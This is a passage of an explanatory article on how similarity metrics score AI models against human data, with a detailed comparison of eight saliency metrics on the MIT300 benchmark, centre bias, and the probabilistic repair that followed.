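# When similarity metrics disagree about whether a model resembles human cognition

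## How a model is scored against human behaviour and brain activity

A similarity metric reduces a comparison between an AI model and human data to one number. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers use these numbers to rank models by how closely they resemble people, whether in which objects they confuse, which parts of a photograph they pick out, or how well their internal activity corresponds to activity in the brain. Several popular scores are not metrics in the mathematical sense, because they can give a different distance from A to B than from B to A. In *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) use "metric" for any function that takes a model and returns a score, and "benchmark" for a set of metrics. When they compared such scores across many vision models, the rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of scores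 tended to rank the models in opposite orders.

### Behaviour and internal activity

Behavioural alignment is agreement between a model's outputs and what people choose, say or look at. Representational alignment is agreement between a model's internal activity and human brain activity or similarity judgements. Matching behaviour does not establish matching internals. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, give the example of two sorting programs, quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by quite different steps. But if two systems respond differently to the same input, they must differ internally, either in their representations or in the step from representation to response. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, conclude that a complete model of the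 brain has to pass tests of both behavioural and representational alignment.

Four kinds of human data recur in this literature. One is fixations, the points where the gaze comes to rest. An eye tracker records them as image coordinates while someone looks at a photograph, and researchers build saliency models to predict them.

Category choices come from people who see an image briefly and pick a label. For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues collected 85,120 such trials from 90 observers, who chose among 16 categories such as chair, dog and aeroplane. *LAION-C* (2025) used the same type of test, giving 19 people 2.5 seconds to look at a distorted image and 2 more seconds to click an icon.

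In an odd-one-out task, people see three objects and choose the one least like the others. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million of these judgements from 12,340 participants, covering 1,854 objects. The collection also includes functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data from three people, who saw 8,740 images over 12 scanning sessions each. fMRI tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, measuring them in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

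Researchers usually compute behavioural scores from fixations and category choices, and representational scores from fMRI data. They can compute either kind from odd-one-out judgements, by having the model pick the odd one out for a behavioural score, or by comparing the distances among its internal activations with the similarities that the human choices imply for a representational one.

### What goes into a score

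The human data limit which questions a metric can answer. In an earlier collection of category choices, different people saw different images, so Geirhos and colleagues could not use it to test whether models and people make errors on the same images. The selection of items matters too. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) compared speech models with the acoustic layout of vowels, a physical reference that can be measured without a model. Changing which vowel categories they compared, while keeping the number of categories fixed, moved the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, more than twice the 0.0545 gap they were trying to measure.

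A model's output is rarely in the same form as people's responses. A standard image classifier's output covers 1,000 classes, while the human observers had 16 buttons, so Geirhos and colleagues grouped the classes using WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. To compare internal activity, researchers have to pick a layer of the network. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) chose the layer that scored best for a brain region on one set of video clips, then reported its score on another set.

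Many comparisons add a fitted mapping, because no unit in a network corresponds in advance to any particular voxel. The mapping is usually a weighted sum of the model's units, with weights learned from the human data. With enough freedom to adjust these weights, the model will match noise. The standard safeguard is cross-validation, which fits the weights on some of the data and scores the model on the rest. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, hold out people as well as stimuli, since a mapping can overfit to either.

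A score is easier to interpret alongside a baseline, the simple predictor it is measured against. xcorr's *How can a neural network be like the brain?* notes that random noise scores about 0 and a system compared with itself scores 1, but that nobody has a ready interpretation of 0.5. A baseline helps at the low end. In the vowel study, pre-trained speech and audio models had a median score of 0.90, while sound features computed without any learning reached 0.85 and networks with random, untrained weights reached 0.50. Measured against the unlearned features instead of zero, the trained models' lead shrinks to about 0.05.

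The noise ceiling is the highest score that the variability of the human data allows. No model can predict every response, because people respond differently from one another and the same person can respond differently on different occasions. Researchers usually estimate the ceiling by predicting some people's data from other people's. Tuckute and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, held out one participant at a time, correlated that person's data with the average of everyone else's, and averaged the correlations.

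The odd-one-out data show how much hangs on the choice of ceiling. Hebart and colleagues fitted a model that predicted 64.1% of held-out choices. Chance is 33.3%, and two ceilings based on agreement between people came out at 67.7% and 68.7%. A common normalisation is

(score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

which puts the model 87% to 90% of the way from chance to the ceiling. When the same person saw the same triplet twice, however, the answers matched 86.3% of the time, and with that as the ceiling the figure drops to 58%. The higher ceiling is probably too generous, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and participants may have remembered their answer. Still, a good part of what looks like noise between people may be stable individual difference, which a model of the average person cannot capture.

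Feather and colleagues want brain studies to report both ceilings, one from repeated measurements of the same brain and one from comparing different brains. Neither ceiling can show that the data measure the right thing, because, as Khaous and Wisniewski note, a systematic measurement error repeats as reliably as a true signal.

The last component is a rule for combining items into one number. It may average over responses, people, or voxels, and the order can matter. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) scores a model against each person separately and then averages the scores. Averaging the people's data first would remove much of the individual variation before the comparison with the model.

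### Four formulas

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) applies when a model gives probabilities. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what a person actually did, flip the sign, and average over all n responses:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the situation on trial i and yᵢ is the person's response. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a response to which the model gave probability 0.5, 4.6 for one at 0.01, and infinite for one at zero, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many good predictions.

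Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used NLL to score Centaur, a language model they trained further on about ten million human choices from psychology experiments. Centaur scored 0.44, against 0.58 for the language model without that training and 0.56 for existing cognitive models. Converted from logarithms back to probabilities, these scores mean that Centaur gave people's actual responses a typical probability of 0.64, against 0.56 for the language model without the training and 0.57 for the cognitive models.

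Spearman's rank correlation compares two lists by their order alone. Replace each value with its rank, find the difference dᵢ between the two ranks of every item, and, if there are no ties, compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. When some models predict tied ranks, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte recommend a different rank correlation, Kendall's tau-a, in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (2014), because a crude model with many ties is more likely to score above the true model with Spearman's.

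Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets round the lack of correspondence between units and voxels by comparing distances. Show the same N stimuli to a model and a person. Within each system, compute how far apart the responses to every pair of stimuli are, which yields two tables of N(N − 1)/2 distances. Then correlate the tables:

D_X(i, j) = d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

RSA(X, Y) = ρ(D_X, D_Y)

where xᵢ is the model's activity for stimulus i, D_Y is the matching table for the brain, and d is some measure of distance. The name covers a family of scores, since the definition fixes neither d nor the type of correlation. Khaous and Wisniewski use Spearman's, Höfling and colleagues use the ordinary Pearson correlation, and Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, use Kendall's.

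Linear predictivity does fit a mapping. On training stimuli, find the weights W that best turn model activity X into brain activity Y, with a penalty λ that keeps the weights small (ridge regression). On held-out stimuli, correlate predicted with measured activity in each voxel v and average:

Ŵ = the W that minimises ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

LP(X, Y) = mean over v of corr(Y_v, (XŴ)_v)

Some groups report the share of variance explained, R², in place of the correlation.

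RSA and linear predictivity can give opposite results for the same pair of systems. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine one system in which 99% of neurons encode signal A and 1% encode signal B, and another with the proportions swapped. Regression scores the two as identical because it can give the rare neurons larger weights. RSA does not reweight neurons, so the dominant signal in each system largely determines the distances, and the two look very dissimilar. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports a related result for networks that solve the same task. Activity irrelevant to the task can dominate the distance tables, so high linear similarity does not guarantee a high RSA score.

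What separates the two methods is an invariance, a change to a model's output or activity that leaves a metric's score the same. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write it as

m(R, R′) = m(φ(R), φ′(R′))

for a metric m, any two sets of activity R and R′, and all changes φ and φ′ of a given type, such as reordering the units, rotating the space or stretching it. Other common scores, such as centred kernel alignment and Procrustes distance, differ from RSA and linear predictivity largely in which changes they leave out of account. An invariance that suits internal activity can be absurd for behaviour. Reordering a network's hidden units changes nothing of interest, but a metric that allowed the reordering of answers would count "certainly a dog" and "certainly a car" as the same response.

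### A reversal with three distances

Similarity metrics can disagree even when there are only three stimuli. In the following hypothetical example, people's judgements and two models each give a set of distances between a cat, a dog and a car.

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| cat–car | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| dog–car | 5 | 12 | 4 |

Model A ranks the pairs in the same order as humans do, so its Spearman correlation is 1.0. Model B swaps the last two pairs. Its rank differences are 0, 1 and −1, so its correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5, which is lower than A's.

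B ranks first on mean absolute error, the average size of the misses. A misses by 9, 7 and 7, an average of 7.67, while B misses by 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.67.

The metrics disagree because of scale. Doubling A's distances and subtracting 19 turns them into 1, 3 and 5. The Spearman correlation stays at 1.0, because changes that preserve order don't affect it, but the mean absolute error falls from 7.67 to 0.33. The lowest error that any linear rescaling can give model B is 0.58, so when both models are fitted this way, mean absolute error also ranks A first.

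Whether to allow the rescaling depends on what the numbers mean. Distances between a network's activations come in arbitrary units, so penalising a model for them would be pointless. But if people had rated dissimilarity on a fixed scale and the model was supposed to reproduce the ratings, A's values would be badly wrong. A also places the cat almost as far from the dog as from the car, a fault that rank correlation cannot detect.

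### What researchers claim on the strength of a score

Researchers often claim that a model explains human vision, meaning that it uses similar computations. Accurate prediction alone is weak evidence for this. Höfling and colleagues distinguish a model that is useful for predicting brain responses from one that shares the brain's method. They found that very different networks earned practically the same alignment scores, so researchers could not tell from the scores which network, if any, used the brain's method. To support the claim that a model does, they ask for stricter tests, including causal ones, where an experimenter changes something and checks whether the model and the brain respond alike.

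The claim that a model can stand in for people is in one respect easier to support, because the model's internals need not match theirs. Binz and colleagues suggest trying out experiments on Centaur before running them, for instance to estimate how many participants a study needs. For that, the model must reproduce the spread of people's responses as well as the average. It must also behave like people when it runs on its own earlier choices, which is harder than predicting a person's next choice from that person's real history.

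A third claim is that a model will generalise as people do. Evidence for this has to come from conditions outside the model's training, such as the distorted images of Geirhos and colleagues, or the experiments with new cover stories and new kinds of problem on which Binz and colleagues tested Centaur. A representational score is a doubtful substitute for such tests. When Bo and colleagues compared 19 vision models with one another, linear predictivity tracked similarity in behaviour only moderately well, so two networks can score as similar on that measure but respond differently to an unfamiliar image.

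## Where people look: eight metrics on the MIT300 benchmark

Saliency models predict where people look in a photograph. They usually output a saliency map, a grid the size of the image in which higher values mark places where people are more likely to look. The standard test for these models is MIT300, a set of 300 indoor and outdoor photographs for which researchers recorded the fixations of 39 people. Each submitted model receives one score per metric, and a model that leads on one metric can trail on another. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, analyzed eight common metrics to explain why these rankings differ.

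### The recordings

MIT300 began in a doctoral thesis by Judd (2011), *Understanding and predicting where people look in images*. Judd gathered the photographs from Flickr and personal collections, showed them to 20 people, and compared ten models under three metrics. A year later, *A Benchmark of Computational Models of Saliency to Predict Human Fixations* (Judd, Durand and Torralba, 2012) reported data from 39 observers. The organisers keep the fixations private, so nobody can train a model on them.

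Observers could look wherever they liked. To keep them attentive, the instructions promised a memory test afterwards, though there was none. A cross in the middle of the screen preceded each photograph, so the first fixation was always central, and the researchers discarded it. Bylinskii and colleagues give the viewing time as 2 seconds, enough for four to six fixations per person. Judd gives it as 3 seconds, as do Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues on the *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark* website, which replaced the original in 2019. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison of metrics, since all eight use the same recordings.

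Four metrics use the fixated pixels directly. The other four compare the model with a fixation map, which the researchers make by replacing every fixation with a Gaussian blur and adding the blurs. The blur has a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle, about 35 pixels here, which is roughly the size of the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. The blur also allows for error in the eye tracker.

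In the formulas below, P is the model's map, Q is the fixation map, i runs over pixels, and F is the set of n fixated pixels.

### Four metrics that use the fixated pixels

Area under the curve (AUC) treats the map as a detector. Pick a threshold and count every pixel above it as a predicted fixation. The hit rate is the share of real fixations above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of unfixated pixels above it. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of hits against false alarms, and the score is the area under that curve. The same number has a simpler reading. Take a fixated pixel f and an unfixated pixel u at random, and see how often the map has the higher value at f:

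AUC = Pr(P_f > P_u)

AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the values, so squaring every value in a map of positive numbers doesn't change it.

The rule for breaking ties between equal saliency values can change a map's AUC a good deal. In *Revisiting Saliency Metrics*, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested a map with only three distinct values, which is close to what many neural networks produce. Its AUC was 0.573 with the ties left in, 0.774 when a little random noise broke them, and 0.790 when a very wide Gaussian was used instead.

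Shuffled AUC has the same formula, but u is a pixel that people fixated in a different photograph. Bylinskii and colleagues draw these pixels from ten other photographs and average the result over 100 draws. If people tend to look at a certain part of any picture, f and u will both tend to fall there, so that tendency no longer helps to tell them apart.

Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) standardises the map and averages it over the fixations:

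NSS = (1/n) Σ_{f in F} (P_f − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of P over all pixels. A score of 1 means that fixated pixels lie, on average, one standard deviation above the map's mean.

Information gain is the negative log-likelihood of the previous section with its sign reversed and a baseline's score subtracted:

IG = (1/n) Σ_{f in F} [log₂(ε + P_f) − log₂(ε + B_f)]

Here B is the baseline map, and both maps must sum to 1. Bylinskii and colleagues used a blob at the image centre as the baseline. The tiny constant ε prevents a logarithm of zero. The score is in bits per fixation, and a gain of one bit means the model typically gave fixated pixels twice the probability that the baseline did.

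### Four metrics that use the blurred fixation map

Similarity (SIM) is the overlap between two maps that each sum to 1:

SIM = Σᵢ min(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

Identical maps score 1 and maps with no common ground score 0.

The correlation coefficient (CC) is the ordinary Pearson correlation across pixels:

CC = cov(P, Q) / (σ_P σ_Q)

Adding a constant to the map or multiplying it by a positive number leaves CC unchanged. NSS has the same invariance.

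Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much information is lost when P stands in for Q:

KL = Σᵢ Qᵢ log(ε + Qᵢ / (ε + Pᵢ))

Lower scores are better. A pixel adds a very large term if people looked there and the model's value is close to zero. A pixel where nobody looked adds nothing, whatever the model's value.

Earth mover's distance (EMD) treats the two maps as piles of soil and finds the cheapest way to reshape one into the other:

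EMD = min Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

where fᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Lower is better here too. The general formula adds a charge for piles of unequal size, which drops out because both maps sum to 1. EMD is the only one of the eight in which a near miss costs less than a distant one. It is also much the slowest to compute, and Bylinskii and colleagues shrank the maps to 1/32 of their size before running it.

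### A blob at the centre against a real person

Bylinskii and colleagues ran five reference maps through all eight metrics and averaged over the 300 photographs.

| Metric | Infinite observers | One observer | Centre blob | Fixation map of another photograph | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM ↑ | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Information gain ↑ | 2.50 | −8.49 | 0 | −6.90 | −1.24 |
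| KL ↓ | 0 | 6.19 | 1.24 | 6.12 | 2.09 |
| CC ↑ | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| NSS ↑ | 3.29 | 1.65 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| AUC ↑ | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Shuffled AUC ↑ | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| EMD ↓ | 0 | 3.48 | 3.72 | 4.59 | 6.35 |

The first column of scores is a noise ceiling. To estimate it, the researchers used the fixations of n people to predict those of n others, for n from 1 to 19. They fitted the curve a·nᵇ + c to the resulting scores and took c as the score that an unlimited number of observers would reach. The estimate is fairly precise for AUC (0.91 to 0.93) but imprecise for SIM, where the 95% interval runs from 0.76 to 1.24 even though the highest possible score is 1.

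The next two columns compare one observer's fixation map, used to predict where everyone else looks, with a centre blob that is the same for every photograph except for being stretched to fit the photograph's shape. The observer's map contains real information about the photograph, but the blob scores better on SIM, information gain and KL. The observer's map scores better on the other five metrics.

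One person's map scores poorly on information gain and KL because it has a few bright spots and is nearly zero elsewhere. Other people look at some of those empty places, and both formulas take the logarithm of the map's near-zero value there. The benchmark sets ε to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, whereas a uniform map of a 1024 by 768 photograph has a probability of about 10⁻⁶ at every pixel. A fixation on an empty pixel can therefore score up to 32 bits lower than it would under the uniform map. Perfect knowledge of everyone's fixations gains only 2.50 bits per fixation over the blob, so a few such misses outweigh many hits.

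The uniform map also beats the person, by 2.09 to 6.19 on KL and by −1.24 to −8.49 on information gain, so knowledge of the centre does not explain the person's loss on these two metrics. The metrics agree because, for very small ε, information gain is approximately the baseline's KL minus the model's KL, converted from natural logarithms to bits. For the uniform map this gives (1.24 − 2.09)/0.693 = −1.23, close to the −1.24 in the table.

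On SIM, by contrast, the person beats the uniform map and loses only to the blob. In an invented example, a picture has five equal strips from left to right. The group spends 40% of its fixations on the first strip and 15% on each of the others. One person looks only at the first strip, so that person's map is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The blob is (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1).

The person scores 0.40 on SIM, because anything above the group's 40% in the first strip doesn't count. The blob scores 0.65 because it overlaps a little with the group's map in every strip. On CC, however, the person scores a perfect 1.00 and the blob scores −0.46. Subtracting 0.15 from the group's values and dividing by 0.25 gives exactly the person's map, so the two maps differ only in contrast, which doesn't affect CC.

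NSS gives the same ranking as CC. On the person's standardised map, a fixation in the first strip is worth +2 and a fixation anywhere else −0.5. The person's map therefore averages 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 over the group's fixations, while the blob averages −0.23. KL, where lower is better, reverses the ranking, with 0.38 for the blob and about 20 for the person, because it penalises empty strips severely and NSS penalises them only mildly.

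AUC also limits how much one missed fixation can lower the score, since a fixated pixel can at worst lose all its comparisons. The person's bright spots win most of theirs, and the person scores 0.80 to the blob's 0.78. Shuffled AUC takes its comparison pixels from other people's fixations, which also cluster in the middle, so the blob loses nearly all its advantage and drops to 0.51. The person stays well ahead at 0.64.

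The person's bright spots are mostly on or near places where others looked, so under EMD much of the soil is already in position. The blob's soil is spread widely and has to be moved to wherever the interesting things are. EMD penalizes the person's misses in proportion to their distance, but no single miss can dominate the score.

These gaps differ a lot in size. On a scale where the uniform map scores 0% and infinite observers score 100%, the person leads the blob by 71% to 67% on AUC, 45% to 41% on EMD, and 45% to 3% on shuffled AUC. The blob leads by only 18% to 7% on SIM. On KL and information gain, the person scores almost −200%, far below the uniform map.

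The blob beat a single observer's map that was narrowly blurred and so, read as a probability distribution, assigns almost no probability to most of the picture. Bylinskii and colleagues point out that a wider blur, or a small constant added everywhere, might well improve the observer's SIM, KL and information gain scores. The result therefore doesn't show that a blob predicts gaze better than a person does.

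### Centre bias

The blob does as well as it does because people tend to look near the middle of photographs, a tendency researchers call the centre bias. In MIT1003, a companion set of 1,003 photographs, Judd found 40% of fixations in the central 11% of the image and 70% in the central 25%.

People tend to look at the center of an image for several reasons. Photographers put the subject in the middle, which Jia and Bruce think may be the main reason. Observers' viewing strategy, the starting position of their eyes, and a tendency in the eye movements themselves also contribute. Judd adds that the laboratory set-up places people directly in front of the screen.

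The sources of the centre bias call for different treatment. If people look at the middle because the dog is there, a model that detects dogs will predict the middle without any built-in preference, and it deserves credit for that. If they look there out of habit, a constant blob can capture the habit without any understanding of the picture. The recordings contain both effects. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) compared five sets of photographs and found that the centre bias differs between them. Its model has a separate setting for how strongly to apply the bias in each set, because the rest of the model already predicts the part that comes from image content.

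**AUC rewards centre bias.** Its unfixated pixels come from the whole picture, and most of them are not near the middle, so a central blob gives the fixated pixel the higher value in most comparisons. Only two of the ten models in Judd's thesis beat the centre map on two of the three metrics, and those two were the only ones with a centre bias built in. On the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's *Leaderboard MIT300*, with tests up to 2022, a centre map fitted to the fixations on all the other photographs has an AUC of 0.783, higher than eleven entries from models that analyse the photograph. In a supplement to the 2012 report, Judd and colleagues mixed a centre map into each existing model, which greatly improved many of them. Blurring the maps helped only slightly.

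**Shuffled AUC penalises centre bias.** A model that shifts probability towards the middle raises its values at the pixels the metric uses as negatives. Two older models on the leaderboard show the effect. The Judd model has a strong centre bias, and AIM, a model by Bruce and Tsotsos that highlights the most informative parts of an image, has none. AUC scores the Judd model higher, by 0.81 to 0.76, but shuffled AUC scores AIM higher, by 0.66 to 0.60.

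Shuffled AUC goes further than ignoring centre bias, because when the subject of a photograph is in the middle, the positives and negatives come from the same region and a correct prediction scores about the same as guessing. Jia and Bruce object that a model can raise its shuffled AUC just by favouring the edges.

Their alternative, farthest-neighbour AUC, takes each photograph's negatives from the photographs whose fixation distributions are least like its own. If a photograph's fixations are on the left, its negatives tend to come from the middle and the right. The metric therefore still penalises a centre blob without penalising a model that correctly predicts the left. In Jia and Bruce's experiments, it exposed both central and peripheral biases more effectively than shuffled AUC, though they judged the choice of negatives partly by their own quality measure. The method also adds a parameter,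 the number of neighbours to draw from.

**Information gain assumes that the model includes a centre bias.** The baseline is the centre map, so a score of zero means that the model predicts fixations no better than general viewing habits do. This makes the score easier to interpret than either AUC. But a model without a centre bias can score below zero even when it captures some of how the image's content affects where people look, because the baseline includes that bias.

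The baseline also has to be good. In the supplement to *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025), Kümmerer and colleagues show that a centred Gaussian often misses much of the structure in a dataset's average fixation map. A model can then gain bits over this baseline by capturing where people tend to look across the dataset, without using the content of the individual image.

### Deleting parts of a correct map

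A model can err by predicting fixations where nobody looked (false positives) or by missing places where people did look (false negatives). To measure how much misses worsen a score, Bylinskii and colleagues set a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the above-average pixels in the true fixation map to zero, then scored the damaged map against the original. They expressed the loss as a share of the gap between the ceiling and the uniform map's score, so a loss of 100% means the damaged map scores at chance.

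| Metric | 25% deleted | 50% deleted | 75% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMD | 2% | 3% | 17% |
| CC | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| NSS | 19% | 34% | 52% |
| AUC | 17% | 36% | 60% |
| SIM | 33% | 61% | 82% |
| Information gain | 114% | 237% | 352% |
| KL | 122% | 270% | 391% |

After a quarter of the salient pixels are removed, the map still has the right shape and three quarters of its peaks. EMD barely changes because the deletions are scattered, so each hole can be filled from intact pixels next to it. KL rises from 0 to 2.55 and information gain falls from 2.50 to −1.78, which are both worse than the uniform map's scores.

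In the first test, SIM fell to 0.78, so the deleted pixels held 22% of the fixation density. Information gain fell by 4.28 bits. Allowing for the small rise in the remaining pixels' values when the map is rescaled to sum to 1, this is a loss of about 20 bits for each fixation on a deleted pixel.

A penalty this steep is reasonable if zero means that a fixation there is impossible. In many saliency models, however, zero was only meant to mark a location as less interesting than the rest, and the metric still treats a fixation there as impossible. Saving a model's output as a JPEG image, which stores 8 bits per pixel, can also round a small but sensible background probability to zero before scoring.

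Random scattered deletion raises EMD far less than missing a whole face on one side of the picture would, because density would have to move much farther to fill the gap left by the face. The deletion test also doesn't cover false positives, where the metrics differ again. A faint haze over the whole background hardly changes AUC, as long as the haze stays below the values at the fixated pixels. It lowers NSS, because the fixated pixels stand out less from the rest of the map.

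### Which metrics rank models alike

The reference maps are extreme cases, so metrics that disagree about them might still agree about real models. To check this, Bylinskii and colleagues ranked the models on the MIT300 leaderboard by each metric and computed the Spearman correlation between every pair of rankings.

NSS, CC, AUC, EMD and SIM form a cluster, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.98. KL and information gain agree closely with each other and least with the rest. Shuffled AUC belongs to neither group. SIM's rankings resemble those of the other four metrics in its cluster, but SIM is more sensitive to misses, so Bylinskii and colleagues sometimes group it with KL and information gain.

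The closeness of NSS and CC has a mathematical explanation. Suppose that fixations are random draws from the fixation map Q. The expected NSS is then the standardised model map multiplied by Q and summed over pixels. Since the standardised map sums to zero, subtracting the mean of Q makes no difference, and

CC = E[NSS] / (T σ_Q)

where T is the number of pixels. The divisor depends only on the human data. On any one photograph, then, the two metrics rank models in the same order apart from sampling noise, and they can separate only through averaging over photographs.

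EMD's place in the cluster is more surprising, because no other metric takes distance into account. Bylinskii and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that EMD, like the others in the cluster, favours centre-biased maps. The second is that the models of the time tended to miss things completely rather than place a prediction slightly to one side. They expected the second explanation to weaken as models improved.

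On this analysis, the groups differ mostly because of modelling conventions. KL and information gain rank models differently from the main cluster of metrics because many submitted maps contained zeros, and shuffled AUC does so because only some models had a centre bias. The rankings agree much more once researchers adjust every model for centre bias, blur and scale. Riche and colleagues had earlier found that KL and shuffled AUC were also the outliers on a different set of photographs, and the same two conventions would account for that result.

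Until September 2014 the benchmark's organisers made such adjustments themselves, reshaping every submitted map so that its values had a standard distribution. This didn't change AUC, but it raised or lowered other scores considerably, depending on the model. Since then, the organisers have left all such preparation to the people submitting.

The metrics still disagree widely about some recent models. In the MIT300 results that Kümmerer and colleagues published in 2025, Clueify has an AUC of 0.881. The only models above it are DeepGaze IIE, at 0.883, and the three versions of their own new model. On NSS, CC, KL and SIM, Clueify is the worst of all the models with a score. Its NSS is 1.49, while nearly all the others exceed 2. A map that puts the pixels in roughly the right order but gets the contrast badly wrong would produce this pattern, since AUC depends only on order.

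### Choosing a metric by purpose

Bylinskii and colleagues do not name a single best metric. For a benchmark like MIT300, which accepts maps of any kind and expects models to predict all of human viewing behaviour, centre bias included, they recommend NSS or CC. Both treat misses and false alarms evenly and require little of the input, and because they are so closely related, reporting one of them is enough. If models output true probabilities, KL and information gain are the better choice. (Submitting a probability and deriving a suitable map from it for each metric is the repair that the field later adopted.)

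Some applications can require different metrics. Cropping a photograph or choosing which regions to compress depends on how much more important one region is than another. AUC discards that information, so Bylinskii and colleagues suggest NSS or SIM. For detection tasks such as surveillance, where missing the target is the more serious error, they suggest AUC, KL or information gain, or possibly EMD if an approximate location is enough.

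AUC seems out of place in the detection list because it doesn't penalise misses severely. In the deletion test it lost 17% for the first quarter of missing pixels, about the same as NSS and CC and far less than KL and information gain. It does suit detection in another respect, because it summarises performance over every possible threshold. Bylinskii and colleagues also noted that AUC had begun to saturate on MIT300, with the leading models scoring too close together for it to distinguish them.

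Jia and Bruce dispute the main recommendation. They estimated the blur used to make the fixation maps of four popular datasets and found standard deviations from 19 to 41 pixels. A neural network learns the blur of its training data, so its CC can fall on a dataset with a different blur even if every predicted location is right. Blur also affects NSS, even though NSS uses raw fixations, because a model that has learned to make wide blobs covers more unfixated pixels. In their experiments, NSS was highest after training on the narrowest blur. AUC also changed, but less. Their objection is weaker for comparisons on MIT300 alone than for comparisons across datasets, because the MIT300 organisers offer MIT1003, recorded with the same eye-tracking set-up, for tuning the blur.

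### Choosing a metric by eye

Some researchers have looked for an outside criterion for choosing among metrics. Emami and Hoberock, whose work Bylinskii and colleagues discuss, split the observers of each photograph into two groups and made a fixation map from each. With the first group's map as the reference, they tested which metric best distinguished the second group's map from a random one. NSS and CC did best and KL did worst. The test puts KL at a disadvantage, because human fixation maps are sparse when they come from few people and KL penalises sparse maps of any origin. The test also assumes that a good metric should score human maps as far as possible above random ones, and Bylinskii and colleagues doubt that one ordering of reference maps suits every use.

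In *A Data-Driven Metric for Comprehensive Evaluation of Saliency Models*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2015) objected that existing metrics, many of them designed by rule of thumb, give conflicting results for the same models. Participants in their study saw pairs of saliency maps and picked the one that looked closer to the true fixation map. The resulting ranking of models was closest to those of NSS, CC and SIM, and furthest from those of KL and EMD. Li and colleagues then trained a neural network on the judgements to serve as a metric, and its results matched people's judgements more consistently than those of any existing metric. Xia, Li and colleagues (2018) developed the approach further in *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*.

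The participants were comparing pictures of maps, so their judgements were subject to visual preferences, which limits the appeal of letting people decide what counts as similar to people. According to Bylinskii and colleagues, the judgements depended mainly on the brightest spots, how compact they were, and whether the two maps had a similar number of them. Contrast also strongly affects how good a map looks, but changing it doesn't alter the brightness ranking of the map's pixels, so the AUC stays the same.

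Dark regions hardly affect people's judgements of how similar two maps are. A background probability of one in ten million per pixel looks as black on a screen as a background of exactly zero, so a person comparing the two pictures can't tell them apart. Under KL and information gain the difference is extreme, because only the nonzero background allows for an unexpected fixation. The low agreement between KL and human judges is therefore weak evidence against KL as a test of probabilities, and a network trained on the same judgements will tend to miss the same difference.

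Visual judgement may be the right standard when people will read the map itself, as when a designer uses a heat map to see which parts of a page stand out. For predicting gaze, the relevant evidence is where the next person looks, which the participants in these experiments were not asked to predict.

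## A repair in saliency research: one probability model, a separate map for each metric

For years, saliency researchers treated the map as the model and scored it directly, although nobody had settled what a value of 0.3 in the map meant. In *Information-theoretic model comparison unifies saliency metrics*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2015) argue that the metrics disagree mainly because metrics and models define a saliency map differently, for instance on whether it should include the centre bias. The same three researchers had tried a first repair in 2014, and in 2018 they proposed a better one, which the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark now uses.

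### Turning maps into probabilities

In *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2014), the first step was to read each map as a probability distribution over where people will look. Dividing a map by its sum makes it a distribution, but usually a bad one. Many models had been tuned for AUC, which depends only on the order of the pixels, so the sizes of their values were arbitrary. The researchers therefore gave each model three adjustments and fitted them to human fixations on 463 photographs from MIT1003:

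- a rising curve that replaces each saliency value with a new one
- a Gaussian blur, for models that are too precise about location
- a factor that depends on the distance from the image centre

The rising curve preserves the ranking of the pixels, so it can't change a model's AUC. In effect, fitting the curve selects the best probability distribution from all the maps that are equivalent under AUC.

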